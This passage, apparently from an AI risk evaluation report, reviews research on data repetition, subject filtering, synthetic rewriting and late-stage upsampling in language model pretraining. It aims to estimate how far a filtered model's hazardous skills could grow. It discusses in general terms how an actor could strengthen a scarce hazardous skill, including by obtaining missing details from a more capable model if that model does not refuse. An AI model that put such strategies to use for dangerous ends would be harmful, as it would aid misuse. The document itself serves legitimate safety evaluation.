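The rule applies to pretraining and may not carry over to later stages. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when fine-tuning on long worked examples of reasoning, repeating a smaller set of examples worked better than using more unique ones with the same compute. More repetition stopped helping once the model could reproduce the examples almost perfectly.

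### Repeating one subject among others

Someone trying to strengthen a single skill would normally repeat only the text on that subject. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs and models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the scarce data was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German text, and the rest was English text that never repeated.

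When German made up a large share of the training data but had little unique text, the loss on unseen German fell at first and then rose sharply. The turning point depended on how many times the German text was repeated, so a share that was harmful with 50 million unique tokens could be safe with 500 million. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the English text, which kept giving the models something new to learn. French, Swahili and mathematical web pages produced the same pattern. A wide range of repetition counts around the best one gave nearly the same loss.

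Their formula for the loss on the scarce subject adapts the earlier one:

D_eff = (1 − h) D + τ U [1 + r₁ (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))],

L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ h.

The first term of D_eff counts the general text, which never loses value. The second counts the repeated text, whose value levels off at a rate set by r₁, and τ is the value of a subject token relative to a general one. The last term of L penalizes giving the subject a large share. E, A, α and γ are fitted constants.

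The researchers fitted the formula to the first half of training and tested it on the second half, where it explained 95% of the variation in loss for German and 88% for mathematics. A version that treated repeated tokens as new explained 78% for each. The formula was less reliable for choosing a mixture. The share chosen with it wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share, while ignoring repetition wasted 88%. When the researchers predicted the best share for a model larger than any used in the fit, the waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German.

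Even at the best repetition count, repeated text did not make up for a shortage of unique text. The model with 539 million parameters averaged 38.8% on German versions of seven benchmarks when it had 50 million unique German tokens, and 42.6% when it had a billion. The difference looks small partly because models of this size scored close to chance on several of the tests. Models with a fixed supply of German text fell further behind those with an unlimited supply as training went on.

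Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also mixed repeated text with fresh web text, but found much lower limits. They tried one to seven repetitions in each of four subjects. The best number was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. When they held a subject's share fixed and replaced unique text with repeats, four repetitions did little harm for mathematics, but results for Wikipedia worsened noticeably after two.

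The gap between these limits and the 15 to 20 repetitions for German is hard to explain fully, but one likely reason is the size of the scarce dataset. The unique text was 2.5% to 10% of the training data in the experiments of Li and colleagues, whereas the 50 million German tokens were only 0.1% to 0.5% of the training data. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions was higher for smaller datasets. In their runs with two scarce subjects, Wikipedia and scientific papers, it was about 30 for the smallest datasets and below seven for the largest. Li and colleagues saw almost no effect of dataset size, but they varied it only fourfold. A narrow hazardous subject would probably be more like the small German dataset, although a share of 0.002% is far below any share tested in either study.

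The studies also disagree about which subjects tolerate repetition. Li and colleagues found that the subjects with the most predictable text benefited most from repetition, with a correlation of −0.94 between the lowest loss and the best number of repetitions. Chai and Xiong found that results worsened faster on more predictable text, especially code. They trained on each source alone, which may explain the difference, but no experiment has settled it. Evaluators should therefore be wary of applying one subject's repetition limit to another.

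Both mixture studies kept the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, constant after a short warm-up. Li and colleagues found that reducing it earlier in training caused overfitting after fewer repetitions. Many developers reduce it, so their models may overfit after fewer repetitions than these figures suggest.

*Specialized pretraining* mixes a subject's text into pretraining instead of saving it for fine-tuning. Tolerance for repetition makes this more practical when the body of text is small.

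### Using broader but poorer text

An actor who runs short of good text can also lower the standard for what to include. Sedova and colleagues tested this with web pages ranked by quality. The top 1% came to 26 million tokens, and wider bands supplied up to 982 million. After 30 billion tokens of training, a model of about 100 million parameters reached a loss of 2.33 with pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. Each figure is the lowest loss across the shares of the training data tested for that band.

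The wider band of text did better because it needed less repetition. When the researchers cut every band to the same number of tokens, the highest-quality text was always best. The band from the 95th to the 99th percentile was ahead for the first 5 billion tokens of training, but then the wider band overtook it. When every band had ten times as much text, the narrower band stayed ahead throughout.

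For a scarce subject, adding introductory or loosely related material might be the equivalent of lowering the quality filter. If so, counting only the best documents would understate how much useful text an actor has. But the experiment ranked general web pages by quality, so it doesn't show how closely text must relate to a specialist subject to help.

### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

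Whether larger models tolerate less repetition depends mainly on whether the amount of text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong express the cost of repeating a whole dataset through one quantity,

z = (r − 1) N / U,

where N counts all the model's parameters. Compared with training on new text throughout, repetition raises the loss by about 0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte.

For a model with 150 million parameters trained for four passes over 750 million tokens, z = 3 × 150/750 = 0.6, and repetition raises the loss by about 0.012 bits per byte. Doubling the model's size alone doubles z and brings this increase to about 0.025, but if the text doubles too, the increase stays at 0.012.

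The same distinction explains most of the apparent conflict between studies. One of these studies, *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026), mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web text and trained every model on 3.74 billion tokens.

| Study | What stays fixed as the model grows | Best repetition count |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | Unique text (1 billion tokens) | Falls from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
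| Zhou and colleagues | Unique text and total training tokens | Falls from 24 at 30 million parameters to 5 at 1.17 billion |
| Chai and Xiong | Unique tokens per parameter | Stays near 4 for web text |
| Li and colleagues | Total tokens per parameter, and the unique text's share of them | Rises slightly |

A scarce subject does not quite fit any of these rows, because developers train larger models on more text overall while the supply of text on the subject stays the same. The German experiments come closest, since each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter while the German text stayed fixed. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training tokens was 9.5% for the model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for the one with 539 million. Both shares amount to about 20 repetitions by the end of training. That was also about the most repetition the researchers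 tried with the larger model on this dataset, so its true optimum could be higher.

In the German experiments, larger models overfit sooner when the share and the number of training tokens were the same. But they reached a lower loss on German before overfitting, and at every length of training the best result came from a larger model. So a model that can repeat the data fewer times before overfitting doesn't necessarily have less room to improve.

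*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the other findings less well. The study devoted 10% of each model's training to repeated documents and varied how many documents shared that 10%, and therefore how often each was repeated. General performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repetitions, about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one with 344 million. At its peak, the harm was equivalent to losing 19% of the training compute for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The larger model was harmed more even though its training data had grown in proportion to its size.

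By contrast, Chai and Xiong found that repetition did less harm to larger models. When they drew half the training tokens from a subset of web text repeated eight times, the penalty fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. Both results could be right, because Chai and Xiong tested a fixed and fairly low repetition count, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for the most damaging one and converted the loss into compute.

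The harm that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured was to the model's general ability. An actor who wants one skill might accept that harm, if it occurs at all. Li and colleagues found that up to four repetitions of mathematical text hardly changed the loss on scientific papers or news.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of these experiments used *dense* models, which apply all their parameters to every token. Many recent large models are instead *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a *router* sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

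*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters and training tokens. The models had from 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total. At the smallest scale, training on the same data about eight times did little harm to dense models, while mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. The mixture-of-experts models were better than the dense ones when all the text was new, but much worse by 32 repetitions.

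How badly a model overfitted depended more on its total number of parameters than on the number in use. Adding experts and making them larger both worsened overfitting. This agrees with the formula of Chai and Xiong, in which repetition does more harm when there are more parameters for each unique token.

Jha and colleagues suspected that the router was partly responsible for the overfitting. By the second half of training, it sent more than 90% of tokens to the same main expert as at the previous check, so each expert would keep training on its own small portion of the repeated text. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making the router's assignments any less fixed. The overfitting therefore seems to come more from what the experts learn than from how the router assigns tokens. With strong dropout, mixture-of-experts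 models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions, though no method matched training on new text.

When fresh web text made up more of the training data, repeated scientific papers did less harm, but repeated code did as much harm as before. Jha and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text needs to resemble the repeated text, though two subjects are too few to establish this. If they are right, an actor with few biology papers could repeat them more times before harming the model by mixing them with general biology text rather than miscellaneous web pages.

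*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models benefit more from repetition than dense ones, which seems to contradict these findings. But its sparse models appear to be networks with connections removed, so they have fewer parameters than their dense counterparts, while mixture-of-experts models have more. Both results make sense if the benefit of repetition depends on the ratio of total parameters to unique text.

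### Repetition mismatch

Developers usually choose a data mixture by testing several in short training runs and using the best one in the full run. That choice can be badly wrong for a scarce subject, because the full run repeats the same data more times. Zhou and colleagues call this problem *repetition mismatch*, and their Wikipedia experiment shows how it arises.

In the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best Wikipedia share for the model with 1.17 billion parameters was 15%. This share came to 561 million tokens from a dataset of 117 million, so the model was trained on each article 4.8 times. A test run one-sixteenth as long has only 234 million tokens. At a 15% share, it would use 35 million Wikipedia tokens, which is less than one pass through the dataset. Even if the test run used only Wikipedia, it would repeat the dataset just twice, too few times for serious overfitting.

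The short test therefore favoured 100% Wikipedia, an error of 0.85 in the share. The correction is to shrink the dataset by the same factor as the run. If both are S times smaller, the repetition count is unchanged:

r = (h D/S) / (U/S) = h D / U.

With one-sixteenth of the Wikipedia text, about 7.3 million tokens, a 15% share again meant 4.8 repetitions. In the corrected test, the best share was 5%, which reduced the error to 0.10. With medical abstracts in place of Wikipedia, the correction reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15.

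Longer test runs can also solve the problem, but they use many more tokens. Without the correction, Zhou and colleagues reduced the Wikipedia error to 0.09 by extrapolating from test runs of two lengths, and to 0.014 with four. One set of test runs at all four lengths used 94% as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6% for the shortest test run alone.

An error of 0.10 is large for a scarce subject. The corrected test recommended a share of 5% when the best was 15%, which is too low by a factor of three. The correction also finds a good mixture without predicting how skilled the resulting model will be. For the medical abstracts, the same mixture gave a loss of 3.91 in the shortest corrected run and 2.69 in a run half as long as the full one. Anyone using small experiments to estimate how much a skill could still grow would also need to predict the skill of the fully trained model.

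The method failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, raising the error from 0.25 to 0.55. That model did best with about 24 repetitions, so the shrunken dataset left it with too little unique text to learn from. Zhou and colleagues ran most configurations only once. They also judged them by loss, so they have not shown that the best mixture for loss is also the best for test scores.

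### Rewriting scarce text

An actor can have one language model restate a document in 20 ways and train another model on the results, instead of showing it the same document 20 times. This *synthetic rewriting* gives the model being trained new wording to learn from, and can bring out facts that are hard to pick out in the original, as the summaries of Wikipedia biographies did for Gu and colleagues.

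*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method for producing new training text from a limited collection. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on this text did better than one trained by simply repeating the collection, and it kept its advantage after both were fine-tuned in the same way. The method took 2.6 times as much compute as repetition at that size and 5.0 times as much for a model with 400 million parameters. The ratio is lower for the larger model because training it takes more compute to begin with.

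When rewriting documents improves a model trained on them, it is often unclear whether the gain comes from better presentation or from knowledge the rewriting model adds. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) separates the two effects by training the rewriter on the limited collection itself, plus only 7 million tokens of outside examples of rewriting. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a generator trained only on the original collection improved a 3-billion-parameter model, so better presentation can help without any outside knowledge.

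A rewriter of this kind can rephrase, condense and connect what the documents contain, but it has no source for measurements or practical details they leave out. An actor could get such details from a more knowledgeable model, if that model could supply them and did not refuse. The extra headroom would then come from the other model, so an estimate should specify which models the actor can use.

*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that rewriting helped most when the source text was already good and did not make up for poor sources. The paper tested rewriting in continued pretraining on Portuguese, with two model sizes and 44 tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain because the rewritten datasets also contained more unique tokens than the originals, and the researchers did not repeat their runs.

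The benefits of rewriting also appear to have a limit. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* cites one study that found gains from synthetic mathematics text levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and another that projected paraphrasing would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. If that projection is right, rewriting would do little to improve the largest open-weight models further unless the rewriter added knowledge of its own.

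## What do experiments that remove a subject from training show?

Removing a subject from a model's training data makes the model much worse at that subject. In one experiment, models trained without medical text did about as well on medical exams as someone guessing. But the drop in performance from removing text poorly predicts how much a model would gain from more of it, especially if the model's original training data included little text on the subject.

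Researchers call this kind of experiment a *data ablation*. They train two models the same way, except that they leave text about the subject out of one model's training data, and they attribute the difference in skill to that text. If both models train on the same number of tokens, other text has to replace what was removed. The difference then reflects how much more the removed text improved the skill than the replacement text did.

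### Converting loss into compute

A rise in loss is hard to interpret on its own, because lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than lowering it from 10 to 9. Researchers therefore convert the rise into *effective compute slowdown*, the factor by which removing the data makes training on the subject less efficient. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and fit their loss on the subject to the compute C used in training: L_b(C) = α C^(−β).
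2. Train a filtered model with compute C_f and measure its loss on the same subject, L_f.
3. Find the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss: C_b = (α / L_f)^(1/β).
4. Divide one by the other: slowdown = C_f / C_b = (L_f / L_b(C_f))^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β turns small differences in loss into large slowdowns. Suppose β is 0.05 and removing beekeeping text raises a model's loss on beekeeping by 10%, from 2.50 to 2.75. The slowdown is 1.1^20, or about 6.7. The model's uncertainty about the next word grows from about 12 equally likely options to about 16, a noticeable decline in performance but much less than a sevenfold one. With the same β, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a 56% higher loss.

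The result is also sensitive to β. The same 10% rise in loss gives a slowdown of 2.6 if β is 0.10 and 24 if β is 0.03. Slowdowns for different subjects are therefore hard to compare unless the fitted exponents are similar.

### Removing medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous skills because models of this size are too weak to be tested on those skills directly.

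The experiments compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier marks as medical. It dropped 18% of the pages, though only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. It also left much medical text behind, because about three-quarters of all pages contained at least one medical token. Token filtering works on individual tokens. Its stricter form replaces each medical token with a placeholder and does not train the model to predict what goes there.

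For the largest model, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown and strict token filtering a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. This means the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The token-filtered model matched an unfiltered one with about 22 million, well below the smallest model in the series. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted curve below the range of model sizes used to fit it. It is good evidence that the slowdown was very large, but not of its exact size.

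Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Both kinds of filtering brought the scores close to chance. Scores on non-medical subjects did not noticeably decline, except for a slight drop in biology after token filtering. Token filtering also made the models' free-form answers to ordinary health questions ten to twenty times less likely to be correct, as graded by another language model. One filtered model's answer about how to tell a cold from Covid described a cold as "characterized by a lack of heat".

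The exams show that the slowdown corresponded to a real loss of skill. They can't show much of the difference between a 30-fold and a 7,000-fold slowdown, because once a score has fallen to chance, losing more skill doesn't lower it further. They also cover only the largest models, since the smaller unfiltered ones had no measurable skill.

### Why the slowdown grows with scale

The slowdown was greater for larger models under both kinds of filtering. On a plot of loss against compute, the filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than the unfiltered ones. If the filtered models' loss falls as C^(−β_f), with β_f smaller than β, then

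slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β_f/β).

With β at 0.05 and β_f at 0.04, for example, a thousand times more compute would make the slowdown four times greater.

The slowdown can grow as models improve even if the gap in skill stays constant. With β at 0.05, a loss gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 5.2× slowdown in compute when the unfiltered model's loss is 3.5, and 9.6× when it is 2.5. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters with and without medical text, and measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. Document filtering raised this loss by 1.2 to 1.4 at every size, with no clear trend. Token filtering raised it by 2.4 in the smallest model and 3.0 in the largest.

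Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap also grew with scale for much scarcer subjects. They removed cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, each of which made up about 0.25% of the training text. The fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model's loss fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

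These experiments suggest that small models improve at a specialist subject mostly by learning general patterns of language, which they can get from any text. Larger models have already learned those patterns, so more of their improvement comes from material found only in the subject's own text. This fits Dai and Zheng's account, in which subjects share common skills but not rare ones.

But the amount of text on each subject also grew, from roughly 2.4 million tokens in the smallest run to 250 million in the largest, so filtering removed about a hundred times as much text from the largest run as from the smallest. A hazardous subject with a fixed supply of text might not follow the same trend.

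### Removing biology, and the damage to related subjects

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

They compared these filters with *selective gradient masking*, which keeps the biology articles but confines what the model learns from them. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

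The table gives each method's compute penalty, meaning how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of p corresponds to a slowdown of 1/(1 − p), shown in brackets.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% (20×) | 96% (25×) | 99% (100×) |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% (1.1×) | 67% (3.0×) | 38% (1.6×) |
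| General knowledge | −10% (0.9×) | −15% (0.9×) | 5% (1.1×) |

The penalties for general knowledge are negative under filtering because more general articles replaced the missing ones. The 100-fold slowdown is less certain than the others because the unfiltered models used to fit the curve spanned only about a 56-fold range of compute, and because a penalty that rounds to 99% could mean a slowdown anywhere from 67-fold to 200-fold.

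The strict filter did much more damage to the related subjects than the weak one, but barely increased the slowdown in biology. The model evidently learned most of its biology from the biology articles themselves. Selective gradient masking suppressed biology more than either filter and did less damage to the related subjects than the strict filter. Masking raised the loss across biology tokens generally, not just on a few words the model could no longer produce.

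Filtering out one subject can also worsen a model's performance in related subjects. Glarou and Jaggi found that removing medical documents raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.30 to 0.49, and that token filtering raised it by 0.61 to 1.01. This effect is larger than the one Rathi and Radford saw in biology exam scores, perhaps because the loss on an answer can change without changing which option the model chooses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of filtering one subject on skill in another as an open question. It is also unknown whether dangerous skills could emerge from harmless text that passes a filter.

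Medicine and biology are also much broader than most hazardous subjects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it removes a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. Removing all of medicine may therefore have a larger effect than removing one specialism, because data on neighbouring specialisms would still contain much of the same material.

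### Filtering for quality is a different question

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, conclude that with enough compute, the best data filter is no filter. They studied *quality filters*, which discard pages that look repetitive, garbled or uninformative, whatever their subject, in the hope of making a model better overall. The filters in the medicine and biology experiments had a different purpose, so the results need not conflict.

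Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text. With enough training, models with 330 million or more parameters did better on the whole sample. A 330-million-parameter model also benefited from extra web pages whose words were in random order.

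The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rose steeply with the amount of text. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake the output of one common filter at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. This prediction extrapolates very far from their samples, which had at most 10 billion tokens.

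The quality-filter experiments measured every model's loss on general text, including educational pages. Discarded pages can contain useful information about many subjects, so a large model may lose more by missing them than it gains from a cleaner collection. An experiment that removes medicine measures loss on medical text, which the developer wants to rise. Both sets of results indicate that large models can learn a great deal from text that a filter would discard. As compute increases, a quality filter therefore becomes less worthwhile, while a subject filter suppresses its subject more.

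If developers relax quality filters as their computing budgets grow, they may unintentionally let in more specialist text on hazardous subjects. Large models can also learn from poor text, which suggests that a few garbled or fragmentary passages on a hazardous subject could teach them something. Mohri and colleagues tested neither possibility.

### Does the damage from removal predict the gain from addition?

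Let S(d) be a model's score after training on an amount d of text about a subject. A perfect ablation measures

S(d) − S(0).

Someone with k times as much text wants to know

S(kd) − S(d).

Removing text on a subject and adding more of it change the score over different parts of the same curve. The two changes would be equal in size if the score rose linearly with the amount of text and the actor doubled that amount, but neither is likely.

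The additive formula for beekeeping, L = 1.6 + 1/(0.67 + 1.8 r^0.5), shows how much they can differ. The table gives the change in loss from two starting shares, with model size and total training held fixed.

| Starting share | All beekeeping text removed | Share doubled | Share raised tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| 5% | +0.56 | −0.13 | −0.42 |

Doubling the text changes the loss much less than removing it does, because the model learns less from each additional token than from the one before. But text on a scarce subject can be increased far more than twofold. A tenfold increase from 0.1% lowers the loss by more than removal raises it. An evaluator who saw only the 0.12 figure might wrongly conclude that beekeeping text could do little to improve this model.

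Removing part of a subject's text gives direct evidence of diminishing returns. Roland and colleagues filtered a 400-million-parameter model's training data when only half of it had labels, so about half the text on each target subject stayed in. An unfiltered model matched the filtered one after 85% of its training, so losing half the text set the filtered model back by only 15%. Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. In both cases, the text the model still saw was enough to teach it much of the subject.

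#### Thresholds

Removing a subject's text has no effect if its share of the training data is below the threshold at which the model starts to learn it, but adding more could still have a large effect. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, removing the biographies when their share was just below the threshold would have made no difference, even though a somewhat larger share would have made them very useful.

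The same caution applies to real facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, deleting the few documents relevant to a rare fact hardly changed the model's accuracy, but adding more documents might still have improved it.

The opposite mistake is possible when a subject is well above its threshold. Removing the text then destroys the skill, but adding more text improves it little because the model had already almost mastered it. This may partly explain the large slowdowns in medicine, since the training data contained a lot of medical text.

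#### Imperfect filters

If the filter misses some text, the experiment measures S(d) − S(ε), where ε is the amount that gets through. A model usually learns the most from the first tokens, so a small leak can hide a large part of the effect. In the beekeeping example, a filter that removed 98% of the text would reduce its share from 5% to 0.1%. The loss would rise by 0.44 instead of 0.56, so the missed 2% would hide about a fifth of the effect.

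Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of their classifier's labels and found that when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Shilov and colleagues found the same when they removed Spanish from a collection of children's stories in English and Spanish. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once a few Spanish stories got past the filter.

Text can teach a model a fact that no single sentence states. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested what facts a language model learned from Persian text. When researchers removed only the sentences that contained both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, the model's overall score was 25.8%. The score was 20.6% when they instead removed every sentence that mentioned the person or thing the fact was about. The researchers think the model had pieced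 some facts together from separate sentences in the same document.

The result of filtering also depends on which labels the filter uses. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, a model trained without any images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time in one set of runs. When a different labelling system was used to choose the safe images, the rate was 15.3%. This may have little bearing on specialist knowledge, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that "0% of the data" means none.

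#### Text that can replace other text

Removing one source of training data may barely reduce a skill if other sources also teach it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports such a case for a model's ability to detect changes to its own internal states. Training on all eight categories of data gave a score of 14.4 points. Leaving out code reduced it to 14.2, but training on code alone gave 8.3. The removal result by itself would suggest that code contributed nothing, even though code could apparently supply over half the skill.

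The example concerns late-stage training and an unusual skill, but specialist subjects often overlap in the same way. Removing papers on one virus might have little effect because papers on similar viruses remain. If the overlap is large, adding more papers on that virus may also have little effect, although a few could contain details found nowhere else.

### What an ablation can still bound

An ablation gives a fairly secure lower bound on the headroom of the filtered model. The unfiltered model has already achieved its score with the missing text, so

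H ≥ S(unfiltered) − S(filtered)

for anyone who has that text and can afford to repeat the training run. Few actors can. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but whether it restores the same skill is a separate question.

An upper bound on the gain from adding text is harder to obtain. If every additional token helps less than the one before, and the filter was perfect, then

S(kd) − S(d) ≤ (k − 1) [S(d) − S(0)].

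Suppose removing all the beekeeping text lowers a model's exam score by 6 points. Doubling the text could then raise the score by at most 6 points, and tripling it by at most 12. For a tenfold increase, the limit is 54 points, which is too loose to be much use. The limit is therefore most informative for subjects that already have a lot of text, where an actor could increase the total by only a small proportion.

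The inequality also fails if learning has a threshold or follows an S-shaped curve like the one Smith and colleagues fitted. A hazardous subject with little training data could well be near the bottom of such a curve, so the bound is least reliable for the subjects an evaluator would most want to use it on.

If removing a subject from training has no effect on the model's score, the score itself can help explain why. If it is high, other text is probably teaching the skill. If it is low, the training data may contain too little text on the subject to improve the skill, and only training with much more would show how far the skill could grow. Training further models with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the subject's text would show whether returns were already diminishing, but each model requires another pretraining run.

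## How much does a skill grow when its data is added, and does it matter when?

Adding a subject's data near the end of training can raise a model's score on that subject by 20 points or more, with only a few per cent more training. Mixing the same data in from the start usually works better, but the further gain is small in most experiments. Experiments that add data measure the change that matters for capability headroom, so they avoid the main weakness of data ablations. But most of them concern mathematics and programming, where data is much less scarce than for a typical hazardous subject.

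### Upsampling at the end of training

Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, ran an early test of late upsampling on models with 7 billion parameters. They trained one model on a fixed mixture. For the others, they dropped the largest and least filtered collection of web pages near the end of training, raised specialist sources from 7% to 35% of the mixture, and raised code from 22% to 35%. They trained every model on a trillion tokens in total, so the upsampling needed no extra compute.

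| When upsampling applied | School mathematics | Programming | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.7% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Last 5% of training | 17.0% | 18.5% | 40.2% |
| Last 10% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 43.2% |
| Last 20% | 23.0% | 23.4% | 42.6% |
| Last 30% | 24.6% | 24.2% | 41.8% |

Mathematics and programming scores were still improving, though more slowly, when upsampling covered the last 30% of training, while scores on the broader MMLU exam peaked at 10%. Blakeney and colleagues recommend upsampling for the last 10% to 20% of training, as a compromise between the chosen skills and general ability. An actor who cared about only one skill would have no reason to compromise. The data mixture that is best for a developer can therefore leave room for improvement in each individual subject.

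The researchers then repeated the 10% run without the mathematical text. The mathematics score fell to 11.4%, below the 14.7% for the model with no upsampling. That model was still trained on some mathematics until the end, so the other model apparently lost part of what it had learned when it went without mathematics for the last tenth of training. MMLU also fell, from 43.2% to 29.7%. Most of its questions have nothing to do with mathematics, so models presumably learn something more general from the mathematical text as well.

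In the 20% run, nearly all the upsampled text was new to the model. Someone training a model on a subject with little available text would have to repeat that text instead. Li and colleagues found that repeated text is a good substitute for new text in mathematics but a weaker one in code and medicine.

*HLAT* (2024) reports similar gains in a 70-billion-parameter model. Specialist text and code made up about 65% of the upsampled data, and performance rose by 10% in mathematics and 5% in coding. The paper also reports that the developers of Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, saw a large improvement in mathematics at 8 billion parameters but little at 405 billion. If larger models generally gained less from upsampling, they would have less headroom.

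Results from more recent models suggest a different explanation. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives scores for several open models before and after their late stages of training. The institute ran the same tests on all of them.

| Model | Extra tokens | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.15 trillion | 12.7 → 41.7 | 7.1 → 10.4 | 59.8 → 63.7 |
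| Olmo 3 7B | 0.1 trillion | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.2 trillion | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Marin 32B | 1.1 trillion | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 69.5 → 75.7 |
| K2 V2 70B | 2.7 trillion | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 | 75.2 → 75.6 |

In mathematics, the smaller Olmo 3 model gained 36 points and the larger one gained 21, but the larger model started with fewer errors to correct. Measured by the share of errors removed, the two models benefited almost equally from mid-training. It removed 47% of the smaller model's errors in mathematics and 41% of the larger one's. In code, it removed 15% of the smaller model's errors and 14% of the larger one's.

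*K2-Horizon* (2026) extends the evidence to a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters. Its developers ran four stages of mid-training, totalling 1.9 trillion tokens, and tested the model after each. Between the first stage and the last, its score rose from 70.7% to 84.9% on graduate-level science questions and from 81.3% to 92.5% on competition mathematics. On MMLU it rose only from 89.1% to 89.5%, and on school mathematics it fell from 95.7% to 95.1%. Large models can evidently still improve substantially late in training, but the improvement is visible only on hard tests. The later stages also added long documents and records of models carrying out tasks, so the gains in science and mathematics can't all be credited to text on those subjects.

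### How much of the gain comes from the data?

Mid-training gives a model more training as well as different data, and developers usually lower the learning rate at the same time. Either the extra training or the lower learning rate could raise scores without any upsampling.

The Allen Institute separated these effects by training copies of one model on different mixtures of 100 billion tokens. One mixture replaced mathematics, code and worked reasoning with more web text and general questions. The model trained on it scored 27.5% in mathematics and 11.9% in code, compared with 57.3% and 31.2% for the mixture the institute eventually chose. Since the amount of training was the same, the differences of about 30 points in mathematics and 19 in code must come almost entirely from the data.

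A third mixture dropped the general questions and instructions to make more room for mathematics, code and reasoning. It raised the scores to 60.8% and 35.6%, but lowered the score on non-scientific multiple-choice questions from 77.4% to 69.6%. This is close to a direct measurement of headroom. Someone who could repeat this stage of training and didn't mind lower scores elsewhere could gain about another 4 points in each skill by changing only the mixture.

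The table of open models also shows that gains depend on what the data contains. OLMo 2's mid-training data concentrated on mathematics, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 29 points in mathematics but only 3 in code. For Olmo 3, the institute added much more code, and the gain in code rose to 12 points.

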